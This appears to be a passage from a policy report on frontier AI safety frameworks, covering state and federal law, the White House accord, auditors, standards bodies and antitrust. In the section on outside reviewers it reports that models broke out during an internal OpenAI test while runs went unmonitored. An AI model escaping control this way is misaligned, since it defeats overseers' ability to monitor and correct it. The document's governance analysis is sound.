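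Securities law also bars companies that sell shares to the public from making false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would consider important, and shareholders can sue for their losses if a company does so. In autumn 2026, Anthropic used a securities filing to disclose that it had met its research threshold, so the law seems to have prompted disclosure faster than the company's own policy did.

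Investor protection law is poorly suited to public safety. It compensates shareholders when a share price falls, not people harmed by an AI system. A company can also comply by disclosing a danger and going ahead anyway. Courts often dismiss claims about vague statements because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk may be too vague to be legally misleading, so a company may face less legal risk if its framework is vague.

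### The case against binding rules

In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) argues that regulators should replace companies' own thresholds with common ones. The best argument against binding rules is that nobody yet knows what they should require. But under self-regulation, Ayobami points out, one company might hold back a model that another would call safe, simply because they define the danger differently. Ayobami proposes four risk levels, each with examples of what a model at that level can do and a fixed consequence for reaching it. At the third level, a company could not release the model without adequate safeguards, and at the fourth, it could not develop the model further until it had them.

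Ayobami's examples for the third level include a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and a model that makes a research team more than twice as fast at producing state-of-the-art capabilities. Anthropic has since dropped the first example from its own policy, and it had to reword the second because a factor of two could mean very different things. If a legislature had enacted both in 2025, companies and courts might now be arguing about a test that Anthropic no longer uses.

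That is a good reason not to write today's thresholds into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to the companies. Ayobami describes a useful compromise from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks wrote their own scenarios for testing their finances. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, and banks ran the tests with their own models. An AI regulator could likewise choose which dangers to test for and which questions to ask, and change them every year, while companies did the testing.

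The states have chosen to regulate lightly and revise later. From January 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, while New York's office can write rules itself.

A second worry is capture, in which the companies end up controlling their regulator. Meta objected to the Code, complaining of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A captured regulator would be unlikely to provoke that complaint from one of the largest companies in the industry. The hybrid laws are more exposed to capture because they let companies write most of the rules. But a voluntary framework gives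 companies even more control, so the risk of capture is a reason to make the regulator more independent rather than to do without one.

Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI than for most industries. The revenue test exempts small companies from the expensive duties, and Latham & Watkins expect developers that already comply in California and New York to need only "modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois law. The audit is the main new expense. Fifty different state laws would be a burden, and President Trump gave this reason for a December 2025 executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". But so far the three states have copied one another's definitions almost word for word. Dougherty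 (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states together make up about 40% of the American AI market, so they may be creating a national standard themselves.

The criticism that law moves slowly is mostly fair. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. Illinois's first audits won't happen until 2028. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By contrast, OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. But speed matters less for duties that don't depend on the state of the technology, such as telling the truth, reporting accidents and publishing a safety report on time.

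Developers abroad are harder to regulate, though American laws can reach some of them. In *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring points out that nothing in SB 53 limits it to Californian companies, and expects the state to apply it to anyone who sells AI products there. EU law likewise covers foreign providers that offer their models in Europe, so a company that wants customers in these markets has a reason to comply. But a foreign developer of an open-weight model may have no customers or property in either place, and a regulator can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Neither binding rules in a few places nor the voluntary frameworks that some companies have adopted can solve that problem.

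### Proposals for a federal law

No federal law yet requires a framework. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a government review of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty would match California's $1 million maximum after four days and reach about $91 million after a year. A company earning $50 billion a year makes that much in 16 hours. The daily penalty is still an improvement, because a company could no longer pay once and continue the violation.

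Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would have given the federal government a power that no state has, but that power would be hard to use. If tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, as happened with biology, the government would lose in court and the company could release the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than legislation already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

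Six weeks later, Amodei published what he called an early outline for legislation. Its first three principles are that companies should assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and embed outside evaluators among their staff. The fourth would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the fifth would control the pace of frontier AI as a whole. State law already includes risk assessments, and Illinois has added audits. Embedded evaluators would go further, because they could see whether a company monitors its experiments, which a yearly audit might miss.

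Legal limits on the pace of AI development would be a much larger change, since every American law so far leaves companies free to develop models as fast as they like. Such limits would also solve the problem of companies rewriting their own rules before a release. Anthropic can shorten or cancel the 14-day wait it now observes before using a new frontier model in its research, but a company could not change a waiting period set by Congress. Someone would still have to decide which models are advanced enough to require a wait, and if the company decided, it would regain much of the freedom the law had taken away.

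A federal law could also leave the country with weaker rules than it has now. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits and is at least substantially equivalent. That condition would not bind Congress. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits, the audits Illinois requires might never begin.

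## Joint pledges, outside auditors and standards bodies

Congress may take years to pass a federal law, but companies can fix some weaknesses in their frameworks without one. A company that writes a framework alone can't count on its rivals to match it. It also checks its own work and measures danger in its own way. In autumn 2026, the leading American developers began addressing these problems with a joint pledge, more outside checking and plans for shared standards.

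### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

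The accord came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft and Huang gathered support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed it, nor did any foreign developer.

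Under the accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, each company should have "four layers of controls and audits". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises these layers. The text set no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the government's new AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

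| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and release, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking | Give a team the power to confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
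| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from everyone above | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to stop. The accord covers governance, where the SaferAI study found most companies furthest behind their best peers. Many of those companies had promised nothing about internal auditors, so the second layer may be a new commitment for some signatories. Rugaber and colleagues point out that other signatories were already doing part of what the accord describes.

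Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Support from outside the government was more qualified. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, argued that developers need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability. Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

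The most detailed criticism is Connor Martin's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, enforceable and possible to monitor. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about safety standards.

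Martin's deeper objection is that a company will move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if safety failures cost it more money than falling behind does, and the accord changes neither cost. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reaches a similar conclusion in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calling for legal liability, regulation and an end to the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions.

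The December deadlines partly answer the objection about wording. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that falsely claimed to have one would risk a deception case. But the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company could meet every December deadline by hiring an undemanding firm to examine one narrow control. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

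The dates don't resolve the objection about money. None of the four layers obliges a company to wait for its rivals, so the accord leaves the race roughly as it was. It could still help indirectly, because auditors whom all six companies trusted could eventually do the checking that a conditional promise to pause requires.

A president can bring six rival companies together and give them all the same deadline, which no single company could do. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told developers to report incidents. Academics scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments only after the fact, but a university or watchdog could publish a table of which companies have met the accord's deadlines on 1 February.

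### Two British proposals

The Dumfries House Principles are broader and vaguer than the accord. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with developers and others at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British–American relations, drafted the ten principles. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stays under human control. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are probably too general for anyone to prove a breach, which may be why Microsoft could sign them after staying out of the accord.

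On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed seeking an agreement between countries, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no text yet, but it could reach developers that no American pledge covers, because China belongs to the G20.

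### Auditors, embedded evaluators and government testers

The accord's third layer allows for an "auditor or evaluator", but the two do different work and need different access. Neither can replace a government tester.

| | Auditor hired by the company | Evaluator embedded in the company | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the controls work as the company claims? | What is the company doing, and what has it missed? | Could this model threaten national security? |
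| Access needed | Policies, logs, incident records and interviews | Months among the staff, with sight of experiments and unreleased models | The model before release, ideally also without its safeguards |
| Main strength | Can apply the same criteria every year | Can notice a problem that nobody asked about | Can draw on secret intelligence about attackers |
| Main weakness | The client chooses and pays | The company can end the arrangement | Often sees only a nearly finished model |

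Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had left some training runs unmonitored. The case shows how much the choice of outside reviewer matters. An auditor who was asked whether the monitoring worked as intended might have reported that it did. An embedded evaluator would have had a better chance of noticing that entire runs were unmonitored. A government tester who received the finished model a month before its release would have come too late, because the models broke out during an internal test.

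Government testing in the United States has grown quickly but remains voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June the president ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The largest companies met officials in August to settle the details. The government has kept the resulting rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

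Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of tests for bioweapons knowledge would help people seeking that knowledge. But if the rules themselves are secret, the public can't tell what it means when a company announces that the government has tested its model. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published while officials were still considering such a scheme, also objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that a group designed with the companies it reviews isn't independent.

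The think tank IFP recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Testers paid by the government don't have to worry about losing a developer as a client.

### What makes an audit independent

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, measured the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became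 much more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

An inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the smoke from a chimney again, but nobody has an agreed measure of whether an AI company's monitoring is good enough. This probably makes biased auditing a worse problem for AI, because an auditor who slants such an uncertain judgment is much less likely to be caught.

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but its third layer includes no test of independence. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, says it is relatively uncontroversial that a professional standard should define the term. It also warns that strict credentials could leave too few people qualified to do the work, and suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit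 tech companies for a living* (2026), a practising auditor argues that such rules protect auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". If two firms bid for a contract, one planning three months of work and the other a week, the second will be cheaper, and the company can call either result an independent audit.

The companies could fix much of this by contract. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. They could appoint each auditor for a fixed term, so that management couldn't replace it the next year over an unwelcome finding, and let it publish a summary that management couldn't edit. They could also adopt Illinois's rules on auditors' independence before 2028. A government agency or professional body would still have to write the standard, because otherwise the companies would make the most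 important decision themselves, namely what counts as an independent auditor.

### What Anthropic has let outsiders do

Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. The best public evidence of what that might involve is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, for which METR staff worked inside the company for weeks.

Anthropic gave METR wide access and let it publish conclusions that embarrassed the company, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had no formal authority and could not delay a model or make Anthropic change its report.

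Wide access is valuable even on its own. It let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have done. But readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see, and METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to be invited back. METR also helped Anthropic write its first framework. Its open disagreement with the company in November suggests these ties have not silenced it, though a less established evaluator might find it harder to disagree publicly.

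Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that publishing the material could help competitors, but that concern doesn't apply to sharing it confidentially with a government. A testing agency with suitable security could review the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions. Academics could repeat the parts of the analysis that rest on public benchmark scores.

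### The planned standards body

An auditor who measures a company only against its own framework, as Illinois will require, can't object to weak rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, possibly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could supply common rules. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they want to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

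A common standard could specify which tests a developer must run for biological risk, how hard it must try to draw out a model's full ability, and what score requires stronger safeguards. That would address Ayobami's complaint that companies define the same danger differently.

Experience in the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that the body's powers will matter more than the quality of its documents. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had power over its members and the backing of a regulator, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at first had neither. A body run by three competitors with no government role starts out more like Responsible Care. It could become more like INPO if members agreed in advance to publish its findings about them, or if cloud providers, insurers and large customers required its approval.

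The plan also overlaps with the accord, whose six signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If the three companies and the six write separate standards, a developer could choose the easier one. Governments could prevent this by naming one standard in their purchasing contracts. Academics and civil society groups could bring expertise and interests that the companies lack, since people who would be harmed by an accident have no reason to prefer a standard that is easy to meet.

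### A proposed limit on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

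Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the actual words had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For a passage of two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that no company could go below without showing that it was ready.

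Perplexity is a practical measure because it falls smoothly as developers add computing power, so a company can estimate before training whether a model will cross the limit. By contrast, a model can reach the pass mark on a biology test unexpectedly.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan had led some of the early research on how predictably measures like perplexity improve. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks.

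The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the floor could stop improving its model's predictions, use all its computers for reinforcement learning, and release a far more dangerous model with the same perplexity. A perplexity limit could therefore become the kind of outdated score that Titus warned about.

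A combination of measures would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. The companies would need someone else to apply whichever measure they chose. Perplexity depends on the test passage, and a company that knew the passage could train on it or tune its model to do badly on it. A university or government laboratory could keep the passages secret and run the test on every company's models under the same conditions.

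### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement among AI developers to delay their next models would closely resemble the agreements the law exists to prevent.

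On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because several executives may lawfully hold the same opinion and each company may slow down on its own. Anthropic's delay of its own training is therefore much safer legally than a joint pause would be. The law thus discourages companies from promising to hold back if others do, which is the kind of promise that works best in theory.

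Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not pursue the companies. Such a signal would give them limited comfort, because customers and state attorneys general could still bring antitrust cases, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

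In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Starting with guidance seems right, because an exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown might also protect companies that used safety as a pretext for raising prices or shutting out a smaller rival. Guidance could separate discussions that carry little legal risk, such as how to test for bioweapons knowledge or report a break-in, from agreements on when to train or release a model. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but they would probably need Congress to protect them from private lawsuits over a joint pause.

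The planned standards body could reduce its legal risk by admitting a wider range of members. A 2004 federal law limits the damages that standards organisations face if they notify the government and if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Giving votes to academics, smaller developers and civil society groups would help the body qualify. A closed group of three market leaders probably would not qualify.

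## Whether developers without a framework should adopt one

The White House accord covers six American companies, and the planned standards body would start with three. Neither includes Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, which make some of the best open-weight models. Outsiders have found no published preparedness framework from any of these five developers.

### Who has a framework and who doesn't

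In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve were among the twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute) had published nothing similar.

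The earlier list, from early 2025, has the same twelve publishers. So no other company published a framework that year after the Paris summit's February deadline.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent systematic check, found no framework from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence until 3 June. One of its older tables had credited Z.ai with a framework, so either that entry was a mistake or Z.ai had counted a document that the institute later rejected.

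| Developer | Signed the Seoul pledge? | Published framework? | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | June 2026 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | June 2026 |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | June 2026 |
| MiniMax (China) | Yes | No | December 2025 |
| Moonshot (China) | No | No | December 2025 |

Newer American developers such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI were not on METR's December list either. State law will require them to have a framework only if they train a large enough model and earn more than $500 million a year.

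A company without a public framework may still have a private one. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to have a framework but to publish no more than a summary of it, and only where necessary. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. It could help Mistral's staff and its regulator, but customers and journalists can't hold the company to it.

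### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It read their public documents and sent each company 35 questions, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A (worth 4.0) to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

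| Company | Published framework? | Grade for its framework | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F (0.65) |
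| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F (0.33) |

The risk assessment grades are more useful than the overall grades for judging whether frameworks help, because they concern the tests that companies ran. The overall grades can't show whether frameworks help, since the quality of a company's framework is one of the six things they measure. All four companies without a framework got an F for risk assessment, and all five with one did better, though xAI only slightly.

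So companies that promise to test also seem to test more, or at least to publish more of their results. The promise may not have caused the testing, because a company that cares about dangerous capabilities is likely to do both. The grades also partly reflect how much companies disclose, since Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey and the institute could not see work they kept private.

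xAI has a framework but finished below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. The reviewers found no procedure in it that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and one of them called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Rules and pledges in China

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a set of AI safety commitments drawn up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", test their models, simulate attacks on their own infrastructure and assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields. As with the Seoul pledge, each company has to turn these promises into its own thresholds and safeguards. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

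Chinese developers also have official guidance. A voluntary national standard on risk management lists weapons development and loss of control among the dangers companies should look for, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends human control and the prevention of frontier risks. Neither has legal force. Shanghai and Shenzhen have binding rules that require advance assessments of high-risk systems, but the institute says they don't directly apply to these three companies.

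The closest Chinese equivalent of a preparedness framework comes from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. A Chinese developer that wanted a framework could adapt this one instead of an American or European one.

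China may also legislate. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. A Chinese law could require tests before a Chinese developer puts its weights online, which no foreign law can do. Once the weights are out, other countries can regulate only the people who use them.

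The institute's reviewers described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity", which seems a little harsh for companies in a country where the state expects to set the rules. But no binding national rule yet defines when a model is too dangerous to release, so for now these developers decide that themselves for each model.

### Who needs one

Titus, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed asking for frameworks only from developers whose models could plausibly become dangerous, with 10^26 training operations as an interim threshold. Titus also intended the threshold to fall as training became more efficient. For example, if efficiency has doubled every year since October 2023, a developer could get the same result by October 2026 with an eighth of the operations, or 1.25 × 10^25, which is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25.

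A threshold that stayed at 10^26 training operations could miss important models. Mistral trained its flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible round number, training would take about ten months to reach 10^26 operations and one month to reach 10^25. Mistral may well have used fewer than 10^26, yet the model solves 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from computer security competitions.

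The lower threshold includes models that aren't dangerous in the relevant way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models trained with more than 10^25 operations, yet Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet safe enough to release without its stricter protections. High training compute is therefore a good reason to start testing a model, but a poor way to decide whether its developer needs a full framework.

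Computing power is an even worse guide for companies that modify other developers' models. A start-up can download an open-weight model and, with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. A company that used 1% would not count, even if its version was more dangerous than the original.

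Revenue shows who can afford an outside auditor, but not whose model is dangerous.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, contains a more direct test for biological and chemical weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have crossed a threshold in this area. Under the template, a developer whose model performs about as well as those models on similar tests presumes that it has crossed the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise.

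This test works for any developer, regardless of its revenue or training spending. One that modifies a model can run the tests on its own version, and one whose scores are far below those of the three models can stop there. The test will sometimes flag a harmless model, because it is based on the caution of three companies that could not tell whether their models were dangerous. Such a mistake does little harm when a company is deciding whether to write a framework. A developer should have a framework if its current model, or the next one it plans to train, could plausibly come close to those scores or to an equivalent level in cyberattacks or automated research.

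### Benefits for a developer that adopts one

By that test, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai either need a framework now or are close enough to needing one to start writing it. The main public benefit would be wider coverage, since the twelve existing frameworks apply only to the companies that adopted them. A framework from one of these five would therefore matter much more than one from a company far behind the frontier.

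The main benefit of a framework to the developer is having safeguards ready in time. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a coding test from 28% to 41%. A dangerous skill might improve as quickly. Anthropic took months to prepare its ASL-3 safeguards and began before it knew whether it would need them. A developer that starts only after an alarming test result has to delay its model by months or release it without safeguards.

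Writing a framework is also easier than it was in 2023. Anyone can copy METR's public-domain template, which is based mainly on the EU's code of practice. It has sample text on testing, safeguards, responsibilities and accidents, with gaps for the company to fill. Much of the work would be legally required anyway for a company that sells an advanced model in Europe or grows large enough to fall under the laws of three American states.

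### Objections to adopting one

The parts of the template that can look ruinously expensive to a small company apply only once a model reaches the relevant tier. Until then, the main expense is testing. For a model that could help with biological weapons, the template calls for thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards, identity checks on some users, and security that would stop most thieves. METR drops the security requirement for a model that is inferior to one anyone can already download, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A company that builds a dangerous model and can't afford to protect it has a good reason not to release it, whether or not the company has a framework.

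A framework may also give false reassurance, and xAI's shows that this worry is realistic. A company can publish thresholds, get credit for having a framework and still have no procedure for acting on test results. This is a reason to reject empty frameworks. To avoid writing one, a developer can publish its test results alongside the framework, say which dangers it has not tested for, and name the person who will decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold, though these steps won't do much for readers who look only at the title.

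Lawyers may advise against publishing a framework, since a company can't be sued for breaking a promise it never made. But not publishing one also carries legal risk, because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. The safest course is probably to publish a short framework that describes what the company already does and adds only promises it has the staff to keep.

Frameworks might also entrench the largest companies, which shaped the existing frameworks and can spread the cost over far more revenue. If big customers began to demand a framework from every supplier, small developers could lose sales for no gain in safety. Limiting frameworks to developers whose models are near a dangerous capability avoids most of this harm.

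Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. Under METR's template, a model in the chemical and biological tier "would not be released with openly available weights". A closed developer with an equally capable model could still sell access to it behind filters. The closed developer would have to use some computing power for the filters, while the open-weight developer couldn't release its product in the form its customers want. The rule affects them unequally because only the closed developer can still restrict how its model is used after release.

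### What the lag between open and closed models means

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

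Suppose a company releases a closed model in January, with classifiers that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. At those rates, an open-weight model of similar general ability comes out in April, and one with similar hacking skill in July or August. If the developer of the later model has taken no precautions, attackers can switch to it, and the classifiers on the closed model no longer prevent much.

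The closed developer's safeguards would still have given software companies about half a year to find and fix flaws with the model's help, which is a useful delay. But closed developers' frameworks can only delay this kind of misuse unless the few leading open-weight developers also hold back their most dangerous models. Both figures are estimates from benchmarks, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

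### Safeguards that stop working once the weights are public

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or can supervise, so the developer can check each request and cut off a dangerous user. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without its developer being able to monitor them. Stanciuc reports that the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 requires four high-end Nvidia chips. These are out of reach for most individuals, but a criminal group could rent them.

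| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them for every user | Each user decides whether to run them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can spot and remove an attacker | The developer can't see who is using the model |
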